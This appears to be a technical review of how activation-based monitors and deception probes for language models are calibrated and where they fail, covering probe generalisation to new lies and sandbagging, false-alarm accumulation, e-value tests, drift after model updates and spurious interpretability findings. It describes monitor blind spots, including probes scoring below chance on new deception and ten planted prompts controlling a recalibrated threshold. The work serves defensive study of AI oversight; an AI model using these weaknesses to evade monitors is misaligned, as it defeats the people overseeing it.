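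Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained probes (small neural networks rather than single directions) on four language models that had been told to lie about simple facts. The AUROC averaged 0.99 on that type of lie and 0.67 on types absent from the training data. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, a probe with a 1% false positive rate would catch about 83% of the familiar lies and 4% of the new ones. On one new type, in which a model changes its answer because a user has stated a harmful purpose, the Llama and Mistral probes were no better than chance. Beyond about 560 training transcripts, adding more examples of the familiar lies kept raising accuracy on those lies but slightly lowered it on new types.

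A probe can even perform worse than chance. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained linear probes on Gemma 3 models, using questions the models answered under instructions to be honest or to lie. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the probe's AUROC was 1.00 on new examples of this kind, 0.460 on deception in roleplay, and 0.147 on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model contradicts its beliefs under pressure. At 0.147, deceptive answers usually score lower than honest ones, so an alarm for high scores would miss nearly all of them. An alarm for unusual scores in either direction might catch some, and in the idealised layer it raises the required shift only from 3.6 to 3.9.

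Kumar tested whether the probes did poorly on the new task because they read the wrong layer. Retraining them at the layer that worked best for that task made the average slightly worse, so the problem was the direction itself. The probes may have learned to detect the instruction to lie rather than the lie. In 29–41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model had given the correct answer despite its instructions, and the probes detected those examples just as well.

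Broader training data can help. The same 27B probes did no better than chance when the model wrote in unfamiliar styles, but adding four styles to the training data raised the AUROC on four other styles to 0.983. However, that test did not cover new kinds of deception.

A single direction fixed in advance can transfer to some new tasks and still produce plenty of harmless outliers. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) built a single-direction probe by contrasting a prompt to act as an honest person with a prompt to act as a deceptive one. On Gemma 2 9B, its AUROC was 0.984 on a game in which the model is told to lie convincingly, but 0.374 on MASK questions about known facts. It also flagged harmless fiction and, in one case, a truthful answer from a model playing a company spokesperson.

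An operator can't detect a wrong choice of subspace from the alarm rate. If the threshold is correct, a probe that misses every anomaly still flags 1% of normal inputs, as a good probe does.

### Principal components and learned dictionaries

A designer who can't name one direction might keep the top principal components, the directions in which trusted activations vary most. These are easy to choose in advance, but high variance doesn't reliably indicate where anomalies will appear. In Keller and colleagues' experiments, reducing the data to its top components before scoring lowered the AUROC to about 0.5. Their planted outliers broke correlations within small groups of attributes, and large-scale variance reveals little about those correlations.

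For known behaviours, the top principal components can be enough. When Kumar trained deception probes on only the first component, the AUROC was between 0.609 and 0.804, depending on the size of the model. With five components it was at least 0.908, and with ten at least 0.977. Linear probes on the full activation scored at least 0.998, and each of those also measures a single direction. The experiment therefore shows only that the direction with the most variance is the wrong one, not that deception isn't a single direction, as Kumar concludes.

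In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) tested which components carry over to new tasks. They trained probes on roleplay deception in Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on two insider-trading tasks and on sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). The table shows the two harder tests.

| Components used to train the probe | AUROC, insider-trading report | AUROC, sandbagging |
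|---|---|---|
| Full activation | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components picked by a language model from descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| About 15 components picked with labels from the new task | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The last row shows that a useful subspace existed among the top 100 components. Yoo and Skapars describe it as an upper bound, because a monitor for unforeseen behaviour would have no labels from the new task. Taking the same number of components in order of variance did far worse on both tasks. In the middle row, the components were truly chosen in advance. A language model read the roleplay examples that scored highest and lowest on each component, described the contrast, and rated how likely it was to generalise. This method is promising but not yet dependable, since it recovered 78% of the possible gain on one task but only 25% on the other.

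A sparse autoencoder trained before deployment also provides fixed directions, but tens of thousands of them. If the latents had Gaussian scores and only high values counted, a Bonferroni scan of 32,000 latents would need a shift of 6.3 standard deviations for 90% power, and a scan of 128,000 would need 6.5. The size of the dictionary therefore matters little by itself. If an anomaly spread over 100 neurons matched one latent, the latent scan would need a shift of 6.3 standard deviations, while the neuron scan would need 27. Real latents are far from Gaussian, however, so the designer still faces the heavy tails and shortage of calibration data described earlier.

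### Unequal shares of the error budget

A designer can favour one direction and still search widely by giving that direction's test a larger share of the target false positive rate α. Bonferroni's rule splits α equally between the tests, but the argument behind it works for any shares that add up to α.

In the idealised layer, a monitor could run three tests and give each a third of the 1% budget.

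| Anomaly | Test that looks for it | Shift needed with the full budget | Shift needed with a third of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the named direction | That direction, either sign | 3.9 | 4.2 |
| On one unknown neuron | Scan of 4,096 neurons | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| Along an unknown direction | Full Mahalanobis distance | 18.4 | 19.4 |

Splitting the false-alarm budget this way protects against naming the wrong direction, with little loss of sensitivity. The shares can be very uneven, because thresholds far out in the tail of a Gaussian change slowly as the allowed error rate shrinks. With only a tenth of the budget, the neuron scan would need a shift of 6.4 instead of 6.0. Splitting reduces sensitivity more when tails are heavy, or when the calibration set is too small to estimate such low error rates.

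The designer has to set each test's share of the 1% false alarm rate before seeing the input. Assigning the full 1% afterward to whichever test looks most alarming is the same as running every test at 1%.

### Sample splitting

Zimek and colleagues also give a more general rule, which is to test a hypothesis on different objects from the ones that suggested it. This requires a group of inputs, because a single input can't be divided in this way. Given 200 requests from one account, the monitor can search the first 100 for the direction in which their average differs most from the normal mean, then test the average of the other 100 along that direction alone. The second 100 didn't influence the choice of direction, so the threshold for one direction is valid no matter how complicated the search was.

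Splitting leaves less data for finding the direction and for testing it, though. If an anomaly shifts all 200 requests equally in the idealised layer, the shift must be about 1.5 standard deviations per request for this procedure to detect it with 90% power. The required shift is 1.3 for a test using the Mahalanobis distance of the average of all 200 requests, and 0.26 for a test along a direction chosen in advance. The direction estimated from the first 100 requests is so noisy that it is typically about 76° from the true one, and only the other 100 requests count towards the test.

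When a search has a known threshold, running it on all the data and accepting the higher threshold can be better than splitting the data. Splitting is more useful when nobody can calculate that threshold or repeat the search on hundreds of normal groups, for example because a person read the first 100 requests and formed a suspicion.

### Choices made after seeing the results

An investigator has to fix everything that affects the score in advance, such as the layer, the token position and the threshold. Fixing only one direction per layer still leaves 96 readings across 32 layers and three token positions. If the investigator reports the most unusual of these, a nominal 1% false positive rate becomes 62% when the readings are independent.

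Choosing a layer before deployment causes less error. Picking the layer that best detects known anomalies overstates the detector's performance, as described earlier, but the alarm rate remains valid if the threshold comes from fresh normal inputs. If the designer instead picks the layer with the fewest false alarms, the reported alarm rate will be too low. For example, if 32 independent layers each have a true false positive rate of 5%, the lowest rate measured among them on 200 normal inputs will average about 2%.

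The choice of best layer may also be largely arbitrary. When Kumar resampled the data, the 95% interval for the best layer ran from layer 9 to layer 61 in a model with 62 layers. Kumar had fixed the study's predictions before collecting any data, but used the data to choose the layer. Yoo and Skapars used layer 15 because an earlier analysis had found that probes transferred best there. If that analysis used the same deception tasks, the layer was chosen using information about the new tasks, when it was supposed to be chosen without it.

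Other choices, such as prompt wording, are easier to overlook. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes, varying the prompts, layers, training facts and token positions. The wording of the honest and deceptive prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, while the choice among three layers explained only 2.7%. A researcher who fixed the layer but tried many prompts would still have been varying the choice that affected AUROC most.

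Their results also show how much the reported accuracy depends on when the probe is chosen. Across ten datasets, the standard prompt pair had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The single probe that did best on separate validation examples reached 0.721, and picking the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results gave 0.797. Part of that last increase is real, since different probes suit different kinds of deception, and part is luck.

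To separate real improvement from luck, Natarajan and colleagues chose the best of 16 probes on half of each dataset and ranked all 16 on the other half. The chosen probe came first again in 45% of cases, compared with 6% by chance. On the MASK questions about known facts, they chose the same probe in nine of ten random splits, so the improvement from 0.374 to 0.697 is probably mostly real. On another MASK dataset, the rankings in the two halves had a correlation of only 0.20, so more of the improvement from 0.565 to 0.727 may be luck. Even when the improvement is real, an operator can get it only by knowing which kind of deception to expect.

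Training results vary randomly, so researchers can also choose which runs to report. Goyal and colleagues trained each probe 64 times. Their contour plots show the best of the 64 results on the test set, while their line plots show the average. An operator who trains one probe should expect a result closer to the average.

A designer can avoid these problems by fixing every setting before collecting the calibration inputs. Any setting that can't be fixed by then becomes part of the scan, and the calibration has to cover it too.

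## Why do alarm rates drift and add up in deployment?

A calibrated monitor has a known false positive rate for one check of one normal input. In deployment, it may check the same answer at every token, process millions of inputs, and keep running while its users and the model change. It can then raise far more false alarms than expected from the single-check rate.

### One answer, a thousand checks

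Suppose a monitor has a false positive rate of 0.1% per token and flags an answer if any token's score exceeds the threshold. If the tokens are independent, it flags a normal 1,000-token answer with probability 1 − 0.999^1,000, or 63%. The probability is 9.5% for 100 tokens and 99.3% for 5,000.

Tokens aren't independent, so the per-token rate alone doesn't determine the rate per answer. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives limits that hold however the tokens depend on each other. If each of n checks has a false positive rate of p, the rate for the whole answer is at least p and at most np (or 100%, if np is larger). In the example, that range is 0.1% to 100%. The rate is at the lower limit if the monitor flags either every token in a normal answer or none, and at the upper limit if no answer contains more than one false alarm. Neighbouring tokens share most of their context,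 so false alarms probably come in runs. If a run lasts ten tokens on average, the monitor flags about 9.5% of 1,000-token answers, compared with 63% if tokens were independent.

The designer can avoid modeling this dependence by giving each answer one score, such as its highest token score, and calibrating it on the highest scores of whole normal answers. This is the same approach as calibrating a scan, with tokens in place of subspaces. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (Ho, Ginting and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a robot that reads gauges, so that correlations between video frames don't affect its decisions.

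A threshold on the maximum still flags long answers more often than short ones. If tokens are independent and the threshold flags 1% of 1,000-token answers, it flags 9.6% of 10,000-token answers. The calibration answers therefore need the same mix of lengths as the live ones.

The designer also has to decide what counts as one unit when measuring the false positive rate. An agent may attempt a task several times, and a 5% false positive rate per attempt becomes about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm over ten independent attempts. Gao argues that the unit should be whatever uses up the operator's alarm budget, which may be a whole task.

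### Adding up evidence with e-values

The maximum doesn't reflect how many tokens look slightly unusual. A sequential test adds up evidence as the answer grows and can raise an alarm at any point. Many recent sequential tests use e-values. An e-value is a non-negative number that averages at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true, so a large one is evidence against that hypothesis. For example, the formula e = 0.5/√p converts a p-value of 0.01 to an e-value of 5, 0.25 to 1, and 1 to 0.5.

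The test multiplies the e-values. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) sets out the guarantee, which follows from Ville's inequality (1939). If each new e-value averages at most 1 given everything seen so far, the probability that the running product ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however long the test runs. At α = 5%, the product has to reach 20. Two p-values of 0.01 are enough, since each converts to an e-value of 5 and 5 × 5 = 25.

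The condition "given everything seen so far" is a strong one for activations. Suppose every token in an answer has the same p-value because the whole answer is about an uncommon topic. If that p-value is below 0.25, every e-value is above 1, and their product grows without limit as the answer gets longer. If answers are long enough, the monitor will flag a quarter of the normal ones, even if α is 1%.

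Calibration can fix this too. In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) monitor language-model agents using a verifier, a separate model that scores each step. At every step, their test estimates how much more likely the scores so far would be in a failed run than in a successful one. This ratio would be a valid running product if they knew it exactly, but they have to estimate it, so they record its maximum over each successful calibration run and set the threshold from those maxima. The method needs labelled failures to estimate the ratio, so it isn't a pure anomaly detector.

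Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, compared two versions of E-valuator with a single calibrated threshold on the verifier's score. They defined a false alarm as any alarm during a safe sequence. On Mistral 7B's solutions to mathematical problems, the "anytime" version exceeded its false-alarm limits of 5% and 10%, possibly because of errors in the estimated ratio. The single threshold had competitive power and flagged wrong solutions earlier, typically about halfway through, so it may be preferable for a monitor that stops generation.

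Other tests on language models have met their targets. *CURA* (2026) describes a test that multiplies evidence from conformal p-values at each step a computer-use agent takes, and reports a false positive rate of 9.7% at a 10% target. The test raised alarms earlier than the paper's main detector but caught fewer failures. *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* (2026) tests text token by token for a hidden statistical signature. Watermarks are easier to test for than anomalies in activations, because the designer controls the random numbers that create the signature and so knows how unwatermarked text should score.

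### When anomalies are rare

Most alarms can be false even when the monitor computes only one well-calibrated score per answer. Suppose one input in 10,000 is bad, and the monitor catches 90% of bad inputs and flags 1% of normal ones. In a million inputs, it then catches 90 of the 100 bad ones and flags 9,999 of the 999,900 normal ones. Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms, or 0.9%, are real.

People who see "90% power and 1% false positives" usually expect a far higher share, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. If π is the proportion of bad inputs, the share of alarms that are real is

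π × power / [π × power + (1 − π) × false positive rate].

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied this formula to computer security. Its example is a small network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. If a detector catches every intrusive record and has a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it catches only 70% of intrusive records, the share falls to 58%. If it catches them all but has a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the share falls to about 2%. Axelsson expected that a security officer would soon learn to ignore such a detector.

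In the first example, half the alarms would be real if the false positive rate were 0.009%. A conformal monitor needs at least 11,000 calibration inputs before it can raise any alarm at that level. The activation monitors described so far were mostly tested at false positive rates of 1% to 10%.

A second monitor can check the flagged inputs. If it had the same power and false positive rate as the first and its errors were independent, about 81 real alarms and 100 false ones would remain. But two monitors that use the same activations probably share many errors, so the second should use other evidence, such as the text.

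### False discovery control without a last input

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the share of alarms in a batch that are false, but it requires every p-value before any hypothesis can be accepted or rejected. *Admissible online closed testing must employ e-values* (2024) describes online multiple testing as handling a potentially infinite stream of hypotheses one at a time.

One online procedure is e-LOND, from Xu and Ramdas (2023), in *Online multiple testing with e-values*. The designer picks a target false discovery rate α and a list of non-negative shares γ₁, γ₂, … that add up to 1. If there have been R alarms so far, the procedure raises an alarm on input t when

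e_t ≥ 1 / [αγ_t(R + 1)].

To see why this works, let N be the total number of alarms at some later time. A false alarm on input t adds 1/N to the share of alarms that are false. The rule raises that alarm only if e_t × αγ_t(R + 1) is at least 1, and R + 1 is at most N, so 1/N is at most αγ_t × e_t. Since e_t averages at most 1 on a normal input, the expected share of false alarms is at most α(γ₁ + γ₂ + …), which is α.

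The argument holds however the e-values depend on each other, whereas earlier methods assumed particular kinds of dependence. This matters for a monitor that compares every input with the same calibration set, because sharing the set makes the e-values dependent. But each e-value must still be valid on its own, so normal inputs have to keep resembling the calibration inputs.

The procedure becomes very strict when anomalies are rare. If the shares never increase, γ_t can't be more than 1/t. At a 10% target, the millionth input then needs an e-value of at least 10 million if there have been no earlier alarms. An e-value based on a conformal rank can't exceed n + 1, where n is the number of calibration inputs, so the monitor would need about 10 million of them. Past alarms make the rule more lenient, but there are few of them when anomalies are rare. If there are no anomalies, the chance of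 ever raising an alarm has to stay below 10%.

If an operator restarted the procedure every day, the thresholds would stay reachable, but the procedure would no longer control the false discovery rate over the life of the monitor.

The guarantee also usually holds only at times fixed in advance, not, for example, at the moment of the 50th alarm. *Admissible online closed testing* presents procedures that limit the share of false discoveries in any set the user picks, at any time.

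More powerful versions exist. *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values* (2026) tested several on New York taxi demand data. The best made 16 discoveries within periods labelled as anomalous, compared with 8 for e-LOND. The labels are incomplete, so this test can't show what share of all discoveries was false. There seems to be no published test of online false discovery control on language-model monitors.

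### When normal inputs change

So far, we have assumed that normal inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration set. New topics, languages or prompt lengths break this assumption, and so does an update to the model, because the same prompt then produces different activations.

Correcting for the number of subspaces can't help, because the correction sets the threshold from the old distribution. A wider search can even make the monitor more sensitive to such a change. The table uses the idealised layer of 4,096 independent Gaussian neurons. Each detector has a false positive rate of 1% until every neuron's standard deviation rises slightly.

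| Detector | False positive rate if the spread rises by 1% | If the spread rises by 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One direction fixed in advance | 1.1% | 1.7% |
| Scan of each neuron | 1.3% | 7% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 8% | Nearly 100% |

The Mahalanobis distance is so sensitive because it adds up the change over all 4,096 dimensions, while normal distances vary very little.

A detector that reads only one direction can still fail if the average benign score shifts. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of benign ones. They then updated the model without changing the probes or thresholds. When Mistral 7B changed from its base version to its instruction-tuned version, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUROC fell by only 0.0058, because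 the scores of harmful prompts had moved too. If benign scores follow a bell curve of constant width, a rise of 1.3 standard deviations in their average is enough to cause this increase in false positives.

Shire and Kim studied 18 combinations of update and dataset in two groups. The false positive rate at least doubled in eight of the first nine and two of the second nine. The groups differed in both the kind of update and how the model received its prompts, so the cause of the difference is unclear. In one case, an update from one instruction-tuned Mistral model to the next, the scores moved the other way, and the probe's detection rate fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, again with little change in AUROC.

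Even brief fine-tuning can push a probe's false positive rate far above its target. After 25 training steps on a safety dataset, the rate in the worst layer was 21 times its target, compared with 1.6 times after 25 steps on general instructions. The average activation had moved almost at right angles to the probe's direction, but it had moved so far that even a small component along that direction affected the rate.

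### False positive rates measured on unfamiliar inputs

Shire and Kim scored the same benign prompts before and after each update, so none of the extra alarms involved misbehaviour. They also tested 250 safe prompts from XSTest, a benchmark that checks whether models mistake safe requests for harmful ones. At one layer of Mistral 7B, the probe flagged 5.3% of these prompts before the update and 48.0% after it. Because the prompts are harmless and come from a different source than the calibration prompts, every alarm on them, including about 120 after the update, was a harmless outlier. Chen and colleagues' detector, described earlier, flagged many harmless outliers on new domains even without an update.

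Gao measured a probe's false alarms when an agent gets new tasks. The agent, based on Qwen2.5-7B, worked on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in the results of tool calls. The probe read the agent's activations just after such a result arrived and predicted whether the agent would carry out the planted instruction. Gao treated up to ten attempts at the same case as one unit and set the threshold on 100 calibration cases. With a target false-alarm rate of 10%, the probe raised a false alarm in 14 of 75 test cases, or 18.7%. A monitor that also used the visible text had a rate of 20.0%.

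Gao's threshold included a margin for an unlucky calibration set, and the chance of 14 or more false alarms without a shift was 0.17%. The calibration and test cases therefore seem to have differed, although both came from the same benchmark. Every case contained an attack, so a false alarm means that the agent met a planted instruction and didn't carry it out, which some operators would want to know about.

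The rate doesn't always rise. In two of Gao's other tests, with the same 10% target, activation probes had false positive rates of 2.0% for recognising high-stakes requests and 8.7% for predicting refusals.

Unfamiliar inputs can also reduce detection power. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), activation monitors had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on familiar kinds of prompt. On reworded prompts, the monitor Latent Guard caught 23% of harmful ones, while the models themselves refused 32% at the same false alarm rate, typically 4.5%. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which studies probes for detecting cyber misuse, also concludes that robustness to such shifts remains difficult for both probes and classifiers based on language models.

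### Noticing the change

After a model update, an operator can run the stored calibration prompts through the new model and see what share exceed the old threshold. Shire and Kim tested a version of this check on many layers, estimating the share from the mean and standard deviation of the new scores. They counted a layer as damaged if its false positive rate had at least doubled or fallen by at least half. The check flagged 91.8% of damaged layers and cleared 89.8% of the others. A rule based on AUROC flagged only 1.9% of damaged layers.

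Stored prompts can't reveal a change in what users ask. To detect one, the operator has to compare recent scores with older ones, and this comparison can itself raise false alarms. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) measured the shift by the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions of scores. This test's false alarm rate rose 5.4-fold on mixed traffic unless the threshold had been set on similarly mixed traffic.

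Sequential tests can fail in the same way. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) monitored the errors of time-series forecasts with a running product of evidence from conformal p-values. On exchangeable artificial scores, the test raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs. On five real data streams that nobody had tampered with, it raised an alarm in all 135 runs, compared with the roughly seven allowed at α = 5%.

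Some of these alarms may reflect real changes in the data, but the test also raised an alarm in all 60 runs on artificial data with no drift. The forecasting system itself produced scores that weren't exchangeable, though Han and Qu did not isolate which part was responsible. Language-model traffic may not be exchangeable either, since requests in one conversation resemble each other and topics vary with the time of day. A sequential test that treats requests as exchangeable could therefore report drift on an ordinary day.

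### Reweighting the calibration inputs

Weighted conformal methods try to correct for a change without collecting new calibration data. Tibshirani and colleagues introduced them in 2019 for covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the relationship between an input and its label doesn't. Each calibration input x_i gets a weight w(x_i), which says how much more common such inputs are now than when the calibration set was collected. For a new input x with score s, the p-value becomes

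p = [w(x) + total weight of calibration inputs with scores ≥ s] / [w(x) + total weight of all calibration inputs].

With equal weights, this is the ordinary conformal p-value.

Suppose a calibration set has 900 English prompts and 100 Welsh ones, but half of today's prompts are Welsh. Each English prompt gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56, and each Welsh one gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. Suppose 9 of the English prompts and 20 of the Welsh ones score at least as high as a new Welsh prompt. The new prompt's ordinary p-value is 30/1,001, or 3%, which would raise an alarm at a 5% target. Its weighted p-value is 110/1,005, or 11%, which is close to the true share of today's normal prompts with scores that high.

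The method can't correct for inputs that the calibration set lacks. If the set contained no Welsh prompts, a Welsh prompt's weight would be infinite and its p-value would be 1, so it could never raise an alarm. Weighting can also hide real anomalies. If a new attack is 100 times as common in live traffic as in the calibration data, and 1,000 calibration inputs have an average weight of 1, the attack's p-value can't fall below 100/1,100, or about 9%. Weighting therefore makes the monitor least sensitive to new kinds of input, which an anomaly detector is supposed to find.

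The operator also has to estimate the weights, often by training a classifier to tell calibration inputs from live ones and converting its predicted odds into weights. In high dimensions, the classifier can separate the two sets even if the distribution hasn't changed. With 4,096 neurons, a linear classifier can almost always separate two random halves of 6,000 inputs from the same distribution. Its odds are then close to zero for every calibration input, so the operator can't use them to tell which ones resemble the live traffic.

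Leong observed this failure in safety classifiers, using activations from their second-to-last layer. For three of four classifiers, the estimated weights all fell to the software's minimum, so they were equal and corrected nothing. Reducing the activations to 32 principal components first helped when the data shifted over time. The share of inputs whose prediction set contained the correct label, which the method is meant to keep high, rose by 33 percentage points for Llama Guard and 20.5 for ShieldGemma. Leong did not repeat this measurement for the other kinds of shift.

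Knowing the weights exactly wouldn't solve the problem. If the mean of each of 4,096 independent Gaussian neurons moves by 0.1 standard deviations, the correct weights put nearly all the weight on a few calibration inputs. The effective number of calibration inputs is the actual number divided by about 6 × 10¹⁷. With the same change in each of 32 dimensions, it is 73% of the actual number. Reducing the dimension makes the weights usable, but they can then correct only for changes that appear in the dimensions kept.

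### Recalibrating on recent traffic

A simpler option after a model update is to rerun benign prompts through the new model and set a new threshold from their scores. When Shire and Kim did this, the average false positive rate returned to within 4% of its target in all nine cases they checked. This required no new labels, because the operator already knew that the prompts were benign. But stored prompts don't represent new topics or languages, so rerunning them can't correct for a change in what users ask.

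Recent traffic represents current use, but it may contain the anomalies the monitor is meant to catch. Suppose 2% of recent inputs belong to an attack, and all of them score higher than normal inputs. A new threshold that flags 1% of this traffic would catch only the higher-scoring half of the attack inputs and miss the rest.

Shire and Kim measured how this problem affects different repairs. One repair keeps the threshold at the same rank among unlabelled inputs before and after the update. When harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5% of traffic, the probe caught only 21–32% of them, and when they rose to 25%, it caught 4–7%. Another repair recomputes the mean and standard deviation of each activation from live traffic. This raised the false positive rate to 4.7–24 times its target, even when only 1% of prompts were harmful. The probe's training data contained equal numbers of harmful and benign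 prompts, so centring the activations on mostly benign traffic shifted the scores.

Stored prompts are vulnerable too if an attacker can add to them. When Shire and Kim put ten high-scoring harmful prompts into a reference set of 1,000, the new threshold flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. In a set that size, a threshold with a 1% target false alarm rate depends on roughly the ten highest scores, so ten planted prompts are enough to control it.

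Excluding every input that raised an alarm from the data used to set the next threshold would keep out the most obvious attacks, but it would also raise the false positive rate with each update. If the old threshold flags 1% of normal inputs and the operator discards them, a new threshold that flags 1% of the rest will flag 1.99% of all normal inputs. After twelve such rounds, the rate is about 12%.

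It is safer to have people review a random sample of recent inputs, including those that raised alarms, and remove only those that involve misbehaviour. By the earlier calculation, a 1% false-alarm target with 90% confidence requires at least 230 normal inputs. If one input in 10,000 is bad, a random sample of that size has about a 2% chance of containing a bad one. During a sustained attack, the proportion of bad inputs would be much higher, and the new threshold would depend on whether the reviewers recognised the attack.

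## Can the features flagged after an alarm be trusted?

A valid alarm means only that something about an input is unusual. To help a reviewer find which features are responsible, a monitor can list the most extreme ones. Making that list is a second search whose errors the alarm threshold doesn't control, so most of the listed features can be noise even when the alarm is correct.

### One real latent and nine noisy ones

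Suppose a monitor scans all 16,000 latents of an SAE and raises an alarm if any latent scores above a threshold. If we assume for simplicity that the scores on normal inputs are independent and Gaussian, a threshold of 4.85 standard deviations above the mean gives false alarms on 1% of normal inputs. Now suppose an input is anomalous in one latent, which scores 6.0, and the monitor correctly raises an alarm.

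The monitor then lists the ten most extreme latents. Nine of them are noise from the 15,999 latents that the anomaly didn't affect. Among that many Gaussian values, the largest is typically about 3.9 and the ninth-largest about 3.3, so a reviewer who checked any one of the nine on its own would calculate a p-value below 0.001.

An easy fix in this case is to list only the latents that exceed the scan's own threshold of 4.85. If the other latents behave as they do on normal inputs, the chance that any of them exceeds it is at most 1%. But this works only because the scan tested each latent separately, so it doesn't work for the many detectors that add up evidence from all the latents.

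Suppose an anomaly raises 1,000 of the 16,000 latents by 0.8 standard deviations each. At a 1% false positive rate, the Mahalanobis distance raises an alarm on about 88% of such inputs. But the anomaly raised only about three of the ten latents furthest from their means, and the list leaves out the other 997 or so. A detector can pool weak evidence from many features, but it needs strong evidence about a particular feature to identify it. The subset that a scan returns can be mostly noise for the same reason.

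In *Discriminative Features for Identifying and Interpreting Outliers*, Dang, Assent and colleagues treat detection and explanation as separate problems. They point out that an anomaly score tells a user little in high dimensions, because it doesn't show which features make the object exceptional. When a detector combines scores from many subspaces, it is also unclear which subspace should explain the outlier. They want a small set of features for each outlier, and warn that data-snooping bias can affect the choice of features.

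Even without noise, the data may not determine which feature is responsible. Suppose an input scores +3 on the first of the earlier pair of neurons, which have a correlation of 0.9, and 0 on the second. Its Mahalanobis distance is 6.9, so it is clearly unusual. Something may have raised the first neuron on an otherwise average input. Or the first neuron's value may be natural, and something suppressed the second, which would normally be about +2.7. Both explanations produce exactly the same activations. The direction in which the input looks most extreme gives the two neurons weights of 15.8 and −14.2, which are too close in size to show which neuron was altered.

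### Findings in networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found small regions of the fish's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotional content. The analysis had tested many regions without correcting for multiple comparisons.

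*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, argues that research into the inner workings of neural networks has the same problem. It uses "dead salmon" for cases where a full analysis produces an explanation even though the system is known to lack the relevant mechanism. The usual test system is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing.

The paper collects examples from several kinds of method. Adebayo and colleagues found in 2018 that saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly matter most to the output, can look plausible even when the network's weights have been randomised. Probes can recover information with high accuracy from randomised networks. Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that SAEs find apparently interpretable features in randomly initialised transformers. A sensible-looking description of a latent is therefore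 weak evidence that the latent reflects something the model learned.

The paper's own demonstration used BERT with random weights and 300 sentences from film reviews. Some principal components of its activations correlated with the reviews' sentiment at p < 0.05. The demonstration deliberately repeated the salmon mistake by not correcting for the number of components and layers, and according to the paper, a correction should remove these findings. But a probe on the same random network also predicted sentiment better than chance, and a multiple-testing correction may not remove that result. Random layers preserve some of the information in the input words, so a probe can read sentiment from a network that never learned to compute it.

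To rule out this second kind of false finding, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes comparing the trained network with explicit alternatives, such as copies with random weights. The researcher runs the same analysis on many randomised copies, and the rank of the trained network's result among theirs gives a p-value, as in other randomisation tests.

Comparison with 100 randomised copies changed several results. Probes for sentiment did much better than guessing in every layer of the trained BERT, but not significantly better than probes on randomised networks in any layer. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, did significantly better than those on randomised networks only in the middle layers. In a third test, probes on the model Pythia-160M predicted the coordinates of places from their names. Probes on the trained model's final layers clearly beat those on the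 randomised versions, although the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer, already contained much of the geographical information.

The results still need to be corrected for the choice of layer. With 100 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/101, which is too high to pass a Bonferroni correction across BERT's 12 layers at the 5% level. Passing would require at least 239 copies. The result for parts of speech is therefore significant only when each layer is considered on its own.

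In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) divided the neurons of image classifiers into groups and asked whether each group had a distinct job. They compared each group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer and corrected the results with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. The groups were disproportionately likely to matter more to the network's accuracy than random ones, but they didn't always matter more on average.

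Random groups were a fair comparison there because the grouping method used the network's weights or the correlations between neurons, not the measure of importance. They would be a poor comparison for features flagged after an alarm, because even on a normal input, the ten most extreme latents are far more extreme than ten random ones. A fairer comparison is the ten most extreme latents of held-out normal inputs. If reviewers find equally convincing stories in those lists, the story they found for the alarm isn't evidence of a real anomaly.

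### Synthetic copies of latents

Knockoffs apply a similar idea to each feature. A knockoff is a synthetic copy that imitates a feature's statistical behaviour but adds no information about the outcome of interest. A real feature is worth selecting only if it predicts the outcome better than its copy does.

In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) used this method to look for latents that carry information about sentiment in Pythia-70M, a small language model. The data were 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. The analysis had five steps.

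1. Of the SAE's 32,768 latents, keep the 512 with the highest average activation.
2. Generate a knockoff for each of the 512 without using the labels. Exchanging any latent with its knockoff should leave the joint distribution of all 1,024 variables unchanged.
3. Train one classifier on the latents and knockoffs together, with a penalty that pushes many of its weights to zero.
4. Give latent j the score W_j = |β_j| − |β̃_j|, where β_j is the classifier's weight on the latent and β̃_j is its weight on the knockoff.
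5. Select every latent with W_j ≥ τ, where τ is the lowest threshold at which

(1 + number of latents with W_j ≤ −τ) / (number of latents with W_j ≥ τ) ≤ 10%.

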